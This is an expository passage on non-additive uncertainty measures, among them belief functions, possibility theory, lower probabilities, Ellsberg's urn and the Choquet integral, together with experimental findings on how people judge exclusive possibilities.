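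The beliefs of 0.5 and 0.2 are also the values of the λ-measure with *λ* = 3, and the undivided mass is *λ* × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) notes that λ-measures are special cases of belief and plausibility functions. Chiţescu's survey states the reverse, but the chip of unknown origin is a counterexample. All of its mass is undivided, so "red" and "orange" both have belief 0, and Sugeno's formula would then give "red or orange" 0 rather than 1 for any *λ*. With three colours, some labels may leave open whether a chip is red or orange while none leave open whether it is red or yellow. A belief function can represent this, but a λ-measure with a positive *λ* can't, because it gives a positive mass to every pair of outcomes with positive values.

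The theory comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Dempster, an American statistician, studied cases like the box of envelopes in the 1960s. His paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* starts with a known probability on one set, such as the envelopes, and links each member to several possible answers to another question, such as the colour of the chip. Shafer turned this into a general theory of evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). He recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) that he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He therefore let people assign some portions of their belief to single hypotheses and others only to groups of hypotheses.

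In Shafer's theory, the masses need not come from a box with known contents. Liu and Yager, in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, describe a person who finds a scrap of newspaper predicting a blizzard for the next day. The person regards the forecast as infallible and is 75% sure that the newspaper is today's. "Blizzard" then has belief 0.75. "No blizzard" has belief 0 rather than 0.25, because an old newspaper is no evidence of good weather. Liu and Yager trace this kind of reasoning back to Jakob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi*, in which a man named Gracchus turns pale when questioned about a stabbing in a crowd. His pallor is evidence of guilt if it comes from a bad conscience, but it is not evidence of innocence if it comes from cold or anger.

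### Shafer's inequality

Belief functions satisfy a weaker form of inclusion-exclusion. For any two events,

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B).

The right side counts once all the mass that guarantees A or guarantees B. The left side also includes mass that guarantees "A or B" without guaranteeing either, like the 0.3 for the chip. If A and B are exclusive, the last term is 0 and the inequality reduces to superadditivity. For three events,

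Bel(A or B or C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A and B) − Bel(A and C) − Bel(B and C) + Bel(A and B and C),

and a similar inequality holds for every larger number of events. Shafer proved that a function on a finite set of outcomes comes from masses exactly when it gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1 and satisfies all these inequalities. Shafer (1979), in *Allocations of Probability*, describes such functions as "monotone of order ∞".

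If the two-event formula holds with equality, the function is a probability and the formulas for three or more events follow. Dubois and colleagues stress that the two-event inequality does not imply the inequalities for more events, so they have to be required for every number of events.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Dempster also gave a rule for combining masses from independent sources. Liu and Yager illustrate it with a bank burglary in which the suspects are Tony, Smith and Dick. A witness whose testimony is 60% reliable reports seeing a big person near the bank, and only Tony and Dick are big. This assigns a mass of 0.6 to "Tony or Dick" and the remaining 0.4 to the three suspects as a group, without dividing it among them. A blurred recording of the burglar's eyes assigns 0.8 to "Smith" and 0.2 to "Tony or Dick".

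The rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the intersection of the two events that had those masses.

| | Recording: Smith (0.8) | Recording: Tony or Dick (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Witness: Tony or Dick (0.6) | Contradiction, 0.48 | Tony or Dick, 0.12 |
| Witness: no information (0.4) | Smith, 0.32 | Tony or Dick, 0.08 |

The rule then discards the 0.48 and divides the remaining masses by their total, 0.52. "Smith" gets 0.32/0.52 = 0.62, and "Tony or Dick" gets 0.20/0.52 = 0.38. The evidence does not distinguish Tony from Dick, so each has belief 0 and plausibility 0.38. The beliefs in the three suspects sum to 0.62 and their plausibilities to 1.38. The result depends on the two sources being independent and on spreading the discarded mass proportionally over the rest.

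### Possibility and necessity

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring how surprised a person would be by an event. Dubois and Prade explain in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* that an event in Shackle's theory is only as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen. In any exhaustive list of exclusive hypotheses, at least one must be completely unsurprising. Zadeh reached a similar theory from fuzzy sets in 1978 and named it possibility theory, and Dubois and Prade developed it further.

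A possibility distribution gives each outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (not at all surprising), and at least one outcome must get 1. The possibility of an event is the largest number among its outcomes. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its complement. Suppose a red chip would not surprise us but an orange one would, so "red" has possibility 1 and "orange" has 0.4. "Red" has necessity 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and "orange" has necessity 1 − 1 = 0. The possibilities sum to 1.4 and the necessities to 0.6.

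The rule that replaces additivity is

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)),

where Π stands for possibility. For necessity, written N, it becomes N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)). Because some outcome has possibility 1, either A or "not A" always has possibility 1. An event can therefore have a necessity above 0 only if it is fully possible, and at most one event in a partition can have a necessity above 0.

Unlike a λ-measure, this measure cannot be turned into a probability by rescaling its values. Any increasing function that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 would leave "red" at 1 and "orange" above 0, so their sum would exceed one.

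Zadeh's rule for "or" in fuzzy sets is also the maximum, but the possibility of "A and B" is not always the minimum of the two possibilities. For the chip of unknown origin, "red" and "orange" both have possibility 1, but "red and orange" is impossible and has possibility 0. "Red and red" is just red and has possibility 1. The parts have the same values in both cases, so possibility is not truth-functional for "and". In general, Π(A and B) is at most the minimum, and it can be lower because the most possible outcome in A may lie outside B. The two are equal in some cases, such as when A and B concern the chips in two unrelated envelopes.

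Possibility can keep excluded middle and a truth-functional "or" because it isn't truth-functional for "not". If "red" has possibility 1, "not red" may have any possibility from 0 to 1. The proof that excluded middle conflicts with truth-functionality relies on "not A" having the value 1 − *x* when A has the value *x*, which isn't true of possibility measures. Necessity, by contrast, is truth-functional for "and", but not for "or" or "not".

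Possibility measures are also a special case of the plausibilities that come from masses. According to *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018), a plausibility function is a possibility measure exactly when the events with positive mass are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. For the chip, a mass of 0.6 on "red" and 0.4 on "red or orange" gives red a possibility of 1 and orange a possibility of 0.4. The events in the blizzard forecast are also nested, but those for the box of labelled envelopes are not, because some labels guarantee red and others guarantee orange, so neither colour is fully plausible.

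### From a vague word to a possibility

Zadeh's 1978 theory uses degrees of membership as degrees of possibility. In Dubois's example about a president's birth date, we know only that the president is old, so the degree to which each age counts as old becomes the possibility that the president is that age. Although "old" is vague, the events are sharp because the president has exactly one age. As a degree of membership, 0.4 for the age of 58 measures how well "old" fits a person known to be 58, while as a degree of possibility it measures how far the description leaves open that the president is 58.

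Possibilities can come from statistical bounds as well as from vague words. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lies at least *k* standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/*k*², whatever its distribution. Dubois turns this bound into a possibility distribution by assigning possibility 1/*k*² to a value *k* standard deviations from the mean, for *k* of at least 1. The possibility that the quantity lies at least two standard deviations from its mean is then 1/4, the highest probability the inequality allows.

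Jain and Basu (2026), in *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency*, distinguish possibility from fuzzy sets because uncertainty differs from vagueness. They extend possibility to a logic in which a statement and its negation can both be true. To keep such cases from distorting the values, they calculate the possibility of "not A" only from situations in which A is false. This restriction is unnecessary for ordinary events, because "not A" is true exactly when A is false.

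### Lower and upper probabilities

Suppose a machine chooses the chip at random, and we know only that its probability of choosing red is between 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of orange is then between 0.2 and 0.5. The ends of each range are the event's lower and upper probabilities, the smallest and largest probabilities we consider possible for it. These are the same numbers as for the box of labelled envelopes.

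Lower probabilities are superadditive and upper probabilities are subadditive. When A and B are exclusive, every probability in the set assigns "A or B" the sum of its values for A and B. This sum is at least the sum of the two lower probabilities and at most the sum of the two upper ones. Lower and upper probabilities are duals, because the probability of A is lowest when that of "not A" is highest.

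Different sets of probabilities can give the same lower and upper bounds for events. If the machine's probability of choosing red were either exactly 0.5 or exactly 0.8, the bounds would be the same as if it could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

The British statistician Peter Walley interpreted the two numbers as prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event occurs, and the upper probability is the least for which the person would sell one. Unlike de Finetti, Walley did not require the two prices to be equal. Dubois explains two conditions on the buying prices. They must avoid a sure loss, which means that at least one probability gives every event at least its price. They must also be coherent, which means that each price is the lowest value that any such probability gives the event.

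A superadditive measure can still lead to a sure loss. If the possible colours are red, orange and yellow, a measure that gives 0 to each single colour and 1 to any two together is superadditive. But someone who used it to set prices would pay £1 each for tickets on "red or orange", "red or yellow" and "orange or yellow". Whatever the colour, exactly two tickets win, so the person spends £3 and gets back £2.

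Prices of 60p for any two colours and nothing for a single colour avoid a sure loss, but they aren't coherent. If any two colours together have a probability of at least 0.6, each colour has at most 0.4, so any two together have at most 0.8. That leaves at least 0.2 for the third. The person should therefore be willing to pay up to 20p for a ticket on a single colour.

Every belief function is the lower probability of some set of probabilities. For the box of envelopes, this set contains all the probabilities consistent with the labels. But *Constructing Lower Probabilities* (2013) notes that lower probabilities in general have much less structure than belief functions.

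Suppose two coins are each fair, but someone may have linked them so that one toss affects the other. "The first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" each have lower probability 1/2. "Both land heads" has lower probability 0, because the coins may always land on opposite sides. "At least one lands heads" has lower probability 1/2, because they may always land on the same side. These values violate Shafer's inequality for two events, which would require the last one to be at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1.

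Now suppose we know only that none of three colours has a probability above 1/2. Each single colour has lower probability 0, and any two together have 1/2. These values satisfy the inequality for two events. Dubois reports that this is always the case when the information consists of a range for each outcome. But the values violate the inequality for three events. "Red or orange", "red or yellow" and "orange or yellow" together cover every outcome, and any two of them share only one colour, which has lower probability 0, so the inequality would require 1 to be at least 3/2. To obtain these values from masses, each pair of colours would need a mass of 1/2 and the undivided remainder would need −1/2.

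Dempster called his two numbers lower and upper probabilities. Shafer dropped these names, which Liu and Yager say had caused confusion, because a belief of 0.5 in his theory need not be a bound on an unknown true probability. It can instead measure how much evidence supports the event. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, and it does not establish whether such numbers are a good guide to belief or action.

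### How the families fit together

The table gives the values for the chip and the range of possible sums over a partition of *n* events, where *n* is at least 2.

| Measure | "Red" | "Orange" | Sum for the chip | Possible sums over *n* events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any monotone measure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 to *n* |
| Probability | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| λ-measure, *λ* above 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Above 0, at most 1 |
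| λ-measure, *λ* below 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | At least 1, below *n* |
| Belief | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| Plausibility | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 to *n* |
| Necessity | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| Possibility | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 to *n* |
| Lower probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| Upper probability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 to *n* |

Probabilities, necessity measures and λ-measures with a positive *λ* are all belief functions. Every belief function is a lower probability, and every lower probability is a superadditive monotone measure. The converses are false. For example, the linked coins have a lower probability that is not a belief function, and the measure that leads to a £1 loss is superadditive but not a lower probability. The duals are nested in the same way. Probabilities, possibility measures and λ-measures with a negative *λ* are all plausibility functions, every plausibility function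 is an upper probability, and every upper probability is subadditive.

A probability measure can divide its total of 1 among several events in a partition, but a necessity measure can give a positive value to at most one of them. A measure on a finite set of outcomes is therefore both a probability and a necessity measure only if it gives a single outcome the value 1, which makes that outcome certain.

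## Ignorance about exclusive possibilities

Suppose we know only that a sealed chip is clearly red or clearly orange. A person whose credences are probabilities must divide 1 between the two colours. With no reason to favour either, they would presumably give each 0.5. A belief function can instead give both colours 0, and a possibility measure can give both 1.

### How the list of possibilities changes an equal split

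Under the principle of indifference, we treat the possibilities on a list as equally likely, but the principle doesn't determine what goes on the list. Suppose the envelope might hold a red, an orange or a yellow chip. Red gets 1/2 if we list "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if we list the three colours. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes how the economist John Maynard Keynes raised this objection in 1921 with the hypothesis "this book is red". If complete ignorance gives every such hypothesis 1/2, then "red", "black" and "blue" add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't total more than 1.

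The same problem arises with continuous quantities. In another of Keynes's examples, a one-pound weight has a volume between 1 and 3 cubic inches, so its density is between 1/3 and 1 pound per cubic inch. If we spread probability evenly over the volumes, a volume below 1.5 cubic inches has probability 1/4. But that is the same event as a density above 2/3, which has probability 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over the densities.

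A belief of 0 and a possibility of 1 do not depend on how many alternatives are listed. Shackle, whose theory of surprise came before possibility theory, imagined four equally qualified candidates for a post. Nobody would be surprised if candidate A got it, even if four more equally qualified people applied. Splitting probability equally among the candidates would lower A's probability from 1/4 to 1/8. However, anyone betting on A should prefer a field of four to a field of eight, and A's possibility does not reflect this difference because it is 1 in both cases.

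A defender of equal splits can answer that some lists are better than others. The candidates are alike in every relevant way, whereas "not red" combines several colours. This answer works well when a problem has natural units, such as the faces of a die. It helps little with a chip when nobody knows which colours were available.

### Probabilities over the ways the chip was chosen

Bayesians can also represent ignorance by assigning credences to the ways in which someone might have chosen the chip. Suppose a person gives credence 1/3 to each of three possibilities: the chooser always picks red, always picks orange, or tosses a fair coin for each envelope. The probability of red is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, the same as for a chip known to come from a coin toss. But if another envelope from the same source turns out to hold a red chip, the credence in "always red" rises to 2/3, "always orange"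 drops to 0, and the coin stays at 1/3. The probability of red for the sealed chip is now 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, while for the chip known to come from a coin toss it would still be 1/2. Probabilities can therefore distinguish ignorance from known randomness, though not through the probability of red alone.

The person still has to assign credences to the three methods, and again faces the problem of the list. Keynes considered an urn of 100 balls, each red or black. We could treat all 101 possible numbers of red balls as equally likely, or we could treat each ball as equally likely to be either colour, independently of the others. Both assumptions give the first draw a probability of 1/2 for red. If the first ball is red and is not put back, the next ball is red with probability 2/3 under the first assumption, but still 1/2 under the second.

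Total ignorance is rare in practice. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that someone facing an experimenter's urn can ask whether the experimenter has rigged it, how, and what results the experimenter hopes for. Such thoughts may favour one colour or balance out.

Another Bayesian reply is that people have to act despite their ignorance. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that a man who has to bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". Ellsberg answered that many people do not feel obliged to act that way. Indifference between betting on red and betting on black doesn't show that a person gives each a probability of 1/2, because someone who looks only at the worst outcome of each bet would be indifferent too. To find out whether people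 act on probabilities, we need to compare more of their choices.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person first chooses between these two bets:

- "Red" pays $100 if the ball is red.
- "Black" pays $100 if the ball is black.

The person then chooses between two others:

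- "Red or yellow" pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow.
- "Black or yellow" pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow.

Many people would rather bet on "red" than on "black", and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for "red" and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

No probability fits this pair of choices. If the person prefers the bet that is more likely to win, the first choice implies P(red) > P(black), and the second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). The yellow terms cancel, leaving P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. This holds however many balls are red and however much the person values $100. The derivation requires that the probability of a union be the sum of the probabilities of its parts, but not that the three probabilities sum to one.

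Sugeno's λ-measures can't fit the choices either, although they need not be additive. Each is a rescaled probability and ranks events in the same order as that probability, so it leads to the same contradiction. A measure that fits has to rank "red" above "black" but "red or yellow" below "black or yellow".

This reversal violates an axiom of Savage's theory called the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same when the ball is yellow, that payment should not affect the choice between them. "Red" and "black" both pay nothing on yellow, and "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. According to Ellsberg, a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after seeing that those choices broke the axiom. This suggests that the choices are not simple slips, though a preference that survives reflection can still be a mistake.

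### The Choquet integral

Lower probabilities fit the common choices. The urn may contain anything from 0 to 60 black balls, so "black" has lower probability 0 and "red or yellow" has 1/3. To compare bets in general, we also need a way to average payoffs with a non-additive measure.

When the values of exclusive events don't sum to one, multiplying each payoff by its event's value and adding the results isn't a sound way to price a bet. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example in which a measure assigns 1/2 to each of three colours. A bet that pays $7, $8 or $9 depending on the colour would then be worth 3.5 + 4 + 4.5 = $12, more than a guaranteed $10, even though it never pays more than $9.

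The Choquet integral, named after the author of *Theory of Capacities*, builds up the payoff in layers. The person is certain of the lowest payoff, so it counts in full. Each further increase counts in proportion to the value of the event that the bet pays at least that much. If the possible payoffs are *x*₁ < *x*₂ < … < *xₙ* and *g* is the measure, the integral is

*x*₁ + (*x*₂ − *x*₁)*g*(payoff at least *x*₂) + … + (*xₙ* − *xₙ*₋₁)*g*(payoff at least *xₙ*).

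A guaranteed $10 is now worth $10, because there is only one layer. Suppose a bet on Ellsberg's urn pays $90 for red, $60 for black and $30 for yellow. The person is sure of $30. They get the next $30 if the ball is red or black, which has lower probability 1/3, and the last $30 only if it is red, which also has lower probability 1/3. The bet is worth 30 + 10 + 10 = $50. If *g* is a probability, the same formula gives the ordinary average.

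For bets that pay $100 or nothing, the integral is 100 times the value of the winning event. The table also includes a less pessimistic rule that Ellsberg proposed, which averages a person's best estimate with the worst case. Here the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, and it has the same weight as the worst case.

| Bet | Winning balls | Choquet value with lower probabilities | Value under Ellsberg's rule |
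|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| "Black" | 0 to 60 | 0 | 16.7 |
| "Red or yellow" | 30 to 90 | 33.3 | 50 |
| "Black or yellow" | 60 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Both columns match the choices people commonly make. The lower probabilities are extreme because they give "red or yellow" the same value as "red", although "red or yellow" may win on up to 60 more balls. Ellsberg's rule avoids this. Its values equal the lower probabilities for an urn that must contain at least 15 black and 15 yellow balls.

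### Schmeidler's axioms

Savage had derived probabilities from axioms about choice. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, did the same for monotone measures. The options in Schmeidler's theory are bets whose prizes can be lotteries with known chances, so we can mix two bets by tossing a fair coin to decide which one applies.

Under the usual theory's independence axiom, a person who prefers bet *f* to bet *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* and a third bet *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*. Ellsberg's urn suggests a reason to reject this axiom. A cautious person may value "black" and "yellow" both at 0 and so be indifferent between them. By independence, a half-and-half mixture of the two should then be worth no more than "black" alone. But the mixture gives a 50% chance of $100 whenever the ball is not red, whatever the proportion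 of black to yellow, so its value with lower probabilities is 50 × 2/3 = 33.3. The two bets hedge each other because exactly one of them wins if the ball is black or yellow.

Schmeidler therefore requires independence only for bets that can't hedge each other. Two bets are comonotonic if there are no two outcomes such that one bet pays more on the first outcome and the other pays more on the second. "Red" and "red or yellow" are comonotonic, but "black" and "yellow" are not. The axioms are:

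- The person can rank all the options, and the ranking is transitive.
- Small enough changes in the chances do not reverse a strict preference.
- If one option's prize is at least as good as another's for every outcome, the person likes the option at least as much.
- The person is not indifferent between all the options.
- The independence axiom holds whenever *f*, *g* and *h* are comonotonic with each other.

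A person who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising the Choquet integral of utility with respect to a unique monotone measure. This measure is additive only if the person satisfies the full independence axiom. Gilboa derived a similar result without assuming lotteries with known chances, because the idea of objective probabilities is controversial.

A further axiom, which describes caution, requires that if *f* is at least as good as *g*, then any mixture of the two is at least as good as *g*. Machina and Siniscalchi report that this holds exactly when the measure satisfies Shafer's inequality for two events. The Choquet integral is then the lowest average that any probability consistent with the measure would give. In the bet that paid $90, $60 or $30, the worst case is an urn with no black balls, which gives an average of 90/3 + 30 × 2/3 = $50, as before.

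It is less clear that the measure expresses beliefs. Suppose one person thinks any number of black balls from 0 to 60 is possible, and gives the worst case a weight of 2/3 and the best case 1/3. Another is sure that the urn contains at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls, and considers only the worst case. Both value "black" at 22.2, and Machina and Siniscalchi note that they make all the same choices about the urn. We therefore can't use choices alone to separate a person's beliefs from their dislike of unknown odds. A Bayesian could even say that the person has ordinary probabilities and dislikes such bets.

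### Raiffa's coin

The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that the common choices are inconsistent. He argued that anyone who prefers "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" should prefer a coin toss between the two preferred bets to a coin toss between the two rejected ones. But both tosses give a 50% chance of $100, whichever ball is drawn. If the ball is yellow, for example, each toss wins on only one side of the coin.

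In Schmeidler's theory, the step to "should prefer" fails because the two rejected bets, "black" and "red or yellow", hedge each other. Each wins exactly when the other loses, so a mixture of them can be attractive even if neither is attractive alone. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but someone who likes hedging has to explain why they don't create a hedge themselves. Ellsberg acknowledged that people who may choose their own colour could toss a coin to pick it. With an urn of red and black balls, they would then win with probability 1/2 whatever the proportions, so they would have no reason to pay more for an urn with 50 balls of each colour.

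### Changing one's mind after new information

Such preferences can also lead people to abandon their plans. Suppose someone holds the bet on "black or yellow", which they value at 66.7, and will learn whether the ball is yellow before the full result. If it is, they win. If it isn't, their bet now pays only on black, while "red or yellow" would pay only on red.

We can update every probability in the set by Bayes's theorem. Given that the ball is not yellow, red has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3. The lower probabilities are 1/3 and 0, so the person would now pay a fee to exchange "black or yellow" for "red or yellow". Since both bets win on yellow, their winnings are the same as if they had held "red or yellow" from the start, which they valued at only $33.30. If they foresee this, they should be willing to pay up to $33.30 not to learn whether the ball is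 yellow. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's theorem never has a reason to pay to avoid such information.

One remedy is to decide in advance and stick to the plan. The person then keeps the bet on "black or yellow" after learning that the ball isn't yellow, even though they would prefer "red" to "black" if they were first offered the choice at that point. Another remedy is to change the updating rule so that it fits the original plan, but then the person's view of the remaining outcomes depends on what they would have won from an outcome that has been ruled out.

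New information can also make a precise credence vague, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a friend who sees both the coin and the chip of unknown origin reports only whether they match, where heads matches red and tails matches orange. Before the report, heads has probability 1/2. If *p* is the probability of red, then heads has probability *p* after "they match" and 1 − *p* after "they don't". Since *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the credence in heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range. A defender can say that this is correct, because the report ties the coin to something about which the person knows nothing. Still, it is odd that the person knows in advance that the report will make their credence about the coin less definite.

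### Separate prices for buying and selling

Walley's separate buying and selling prices are one reply to the sure-loss argument. Someone who knows nothing about where the chip came from can refuse to pay anything for a £1 ticket on either colour, and refuse to sell one for less than £1. On Ellsberg's urn, they would buy or sell "red" at $33.30, but would pay nothing for "black" and sell it only for $66.70 or more.

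No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from such a person. They accept a trade only if its average gain is at least zero under every probability in their set. The same is then true of any collection of trades they accept, so no such collection can lose money in every case. The person therefore keeps the argument's premise that acceptable trades are acceptable together. They reject the package principle, since they pay nothing for a ticket on red or orange alone but up to £1 for the pair.

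This caution can lead to missed opportunities. Suppose a seller offers a ticket on red for 1p and later a ticket on orange for 1p. A cautious person who judges each offer separately refuses both and misses a certain gain of 98p. If they know both offers are coming, they can plan to buy both. If they don't, a defender can say that refusing the first ticket was reasonable at the time. But refusing the second as well leaves them with nothing, while a person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have bought both tickets without any planning.

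Another approach is to keep a single price but limit the bookmaker. *Coherence without additivity* (2003) considers only sure losses from comonotonic bets, and finds that prices safe from these are Choquet integrals. Tickets on red and orange are not comonotonic, so a bookmaker under this restriction can't combine them to exploit beliefs of 0 and 0. But the restriction needs its own justification, since real bookmakers would not follow it.

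### Jaffray's bets on what the evidence establishes

The French decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray instead changed the condition under which a ticket pays. *Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015) describes his scheme alongside de Finetti's, in which the facts eventually settle every bet. In Jaffray's scheme, the bettors may end up with only partial information, and a ticket pays only if that information guarantees that its event occurs.

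Suppose Anna sells tickets on the colour of a chip from the box of labelled envelopes, at 50p for red and 20p for orange. If the bets are settled by opening the envelope, a buyer of both tickets pays 70p and collects £1, so Anna loses 30p whatever the colour. Now suppose the label settles the bets instead. Anna still loses 30p if it reads "red" or "orange", but if it is too smudged to read, neither ticket pays and she keeps the 70p, so her loss is no longer certain. Jaffray proved that a set of prices avoids a sure loss under such rules exactly when it agrees with some belief function.

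This gives belief functions a betting interpretation as exact as de Finetti's for probabilities. It does not refute de Finetti, because Jaffray's tickets are bets on the state of the evidence, and belief functions were already additive over those states. Someone who expects the envelope to be opened still needs Walley's separate prices, or another reply, to defend 50p and 20p.

### How people choose between known and unknown odds

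Ellsberg relied on informal questioning, but experimenters have since tested his urn problems many times. Machina and Siniscalchi report that most of these experiments confirm a widespread dislike of unknown odds, among business owners, actuaries and executives as well as students. The share of people who make the common pair of choices depends on the urn and the question. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the proportion of red balls from 20% to 50% and found the most violations of the sure-thing principle at 33%, close to Ellsberg's original proportion. Several teams found that the dislike of unknown odds shrinks substantially when people price each bet separately instead of choosing between two.

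People also sometimes prefer unknown odds. Ellsberg described one urn with ten balls of each of ten colours and another with 100 balls in an unknown mixture of those colours. A bet on red has a 10% chance of winning with the first urn, but Ellsberg expected a significant number of people to prefer the second, where the chance might be much higher. Later experiments found this pattern for small chances of winning. The pattern conflicts with both probabilities and lower probabilities, since lower probabilities would favour the known 10%.

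Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a topic would rather bet on their own judgment than on a chance event they think equally likely. They will even pay extra to do so, although their judgments are less certain than the odds of a lottery. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, adjusted the known odds until people were indifferent between known and unknown bets. In their experiment, the principle of indifference predicted choices better than its rivals, and dislike of unknown odds was only a secondary effect.

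Some people avoid unknown odds even when these cannot lower their chance of winning. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back and draws again, and a bet pays if the colours match. If the share of red balls is *p*, the chance of a match is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 1/2 when *p* is 1/2 and higher for any other mixture, so an urn with an unknown mixture is at least as good as one with equal numbers. Experimenters have found that people frequently choose the one with equal numbers anyway. Neither an additive credence nor a cautious set of probabilities explains that choice, so the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn experiment may come partly from a dislike of not knowing.

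### How people judge exclusive possibilities

When people estimate probabilities directly, the sum often depends on how many possibilities there are. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four exclusive and exhaustive outcomes:

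| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The 95% confidence interval was 134% to 194%, so the excess over 100% is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers then gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half estimated the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%.

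Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, had predicted this combination. Their theory attaches probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to events. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, based on the evidence that comes to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

The judgments of A and of B then sum to one by definition. But a vague description such as "some other outcome" usually has less support than its parts have in total when listed separately. Suppose each of four outcomes has support 1 when named, but any three grouped as "some other outcome" have support 2 instead of 3. Each outcome then gets a judged probability of 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and the four judgments sum to 4/3. In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, Brenner and Koehler (1999) study how packing alternatives together reduces their support.

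Redelmeier and colleagues also showed that one event can get two different probabilities. They asked 59 doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and the other group's list had three more diagnoses. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but on the long list it totalled 69% together with the three added diagnoses. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Equal shares would have been 33% and 17%, so the average for this diagnosis fell about as much as the principle of indifference predicts. But the doctors did not simply split the total equally, since they gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list.

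Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, connected such judgments with bets. In one experiment, people judged how likely various teams, divisions and conferences were to win the 1995 professional basketball playoffs, and gave cash values for bets on them. In the other, people learned about a simulated economy and judged how its indicators would move. In the simulated economy, the judged probabilities of two complementary events summed to nearly one, while those for lists that divided the possibilities more finely summed to more. The cash values of bets on a finer list also added up to more than the prize, although only one of the bets could win.

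The finding that people's judgments of two complements sum to one has limits. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* argues that asking people for a number draws their attention to the alternative, because they divide a 100-point scale between the two hypotheses. Their sense of certainty might not add up in this way. In other experiments, judgments of two complements have summed to less or more than one. Listing untypical examples of a category can also lower a judgment instead of raising it.

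These findings do not support belief functions or possibility measures as descriptions of ordinary judgment. Beliefs over a partition sum to at most one, and plausibilities of two complements that sum to more than one would not match the observed 99%. More fundamentally, a monotone measure gives each event one value, however someone describes it. The doctors gave the same possibilities 50% under one description and 69% under another, which violates this rule whether or not the measure is additive.

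The findings also don't settle how people should judge probabilities. Each physician in Tel Aviv estimated only one outcome, so the 164% is a sum of group averages, and no physician gave four estimates that added up to more than 100%. A physician who noticed such a total in their own estimates would presumably correct it. Ellsberg's choices give critics of additivity a somewhat better case, because people who make those choices often want to keep them.

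### Indeterminate credences

Keynes doubted that we can always compare two probabilities. A person setting out for a walk may be unable to say that rain is more likely than no rain, less likely, or equally likely. Philosophers who take this view usually represent the person's beliefs by a set of probabilities for rain. The person considers rain more likely than no rain only if every probability in the set is above one half.

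Small pieces of evidence provide an argument for such sets. If the walker's credence in rain were exactly 1/2, one slightly darker cloud should make the walker think rain more likely than not. Often the walker seems just as undecided as before, which suggests that the walker had no precise credence of 1/2. A defender of precise credences can reply that people don't know their own credences exactly, so they may not notice a small change.

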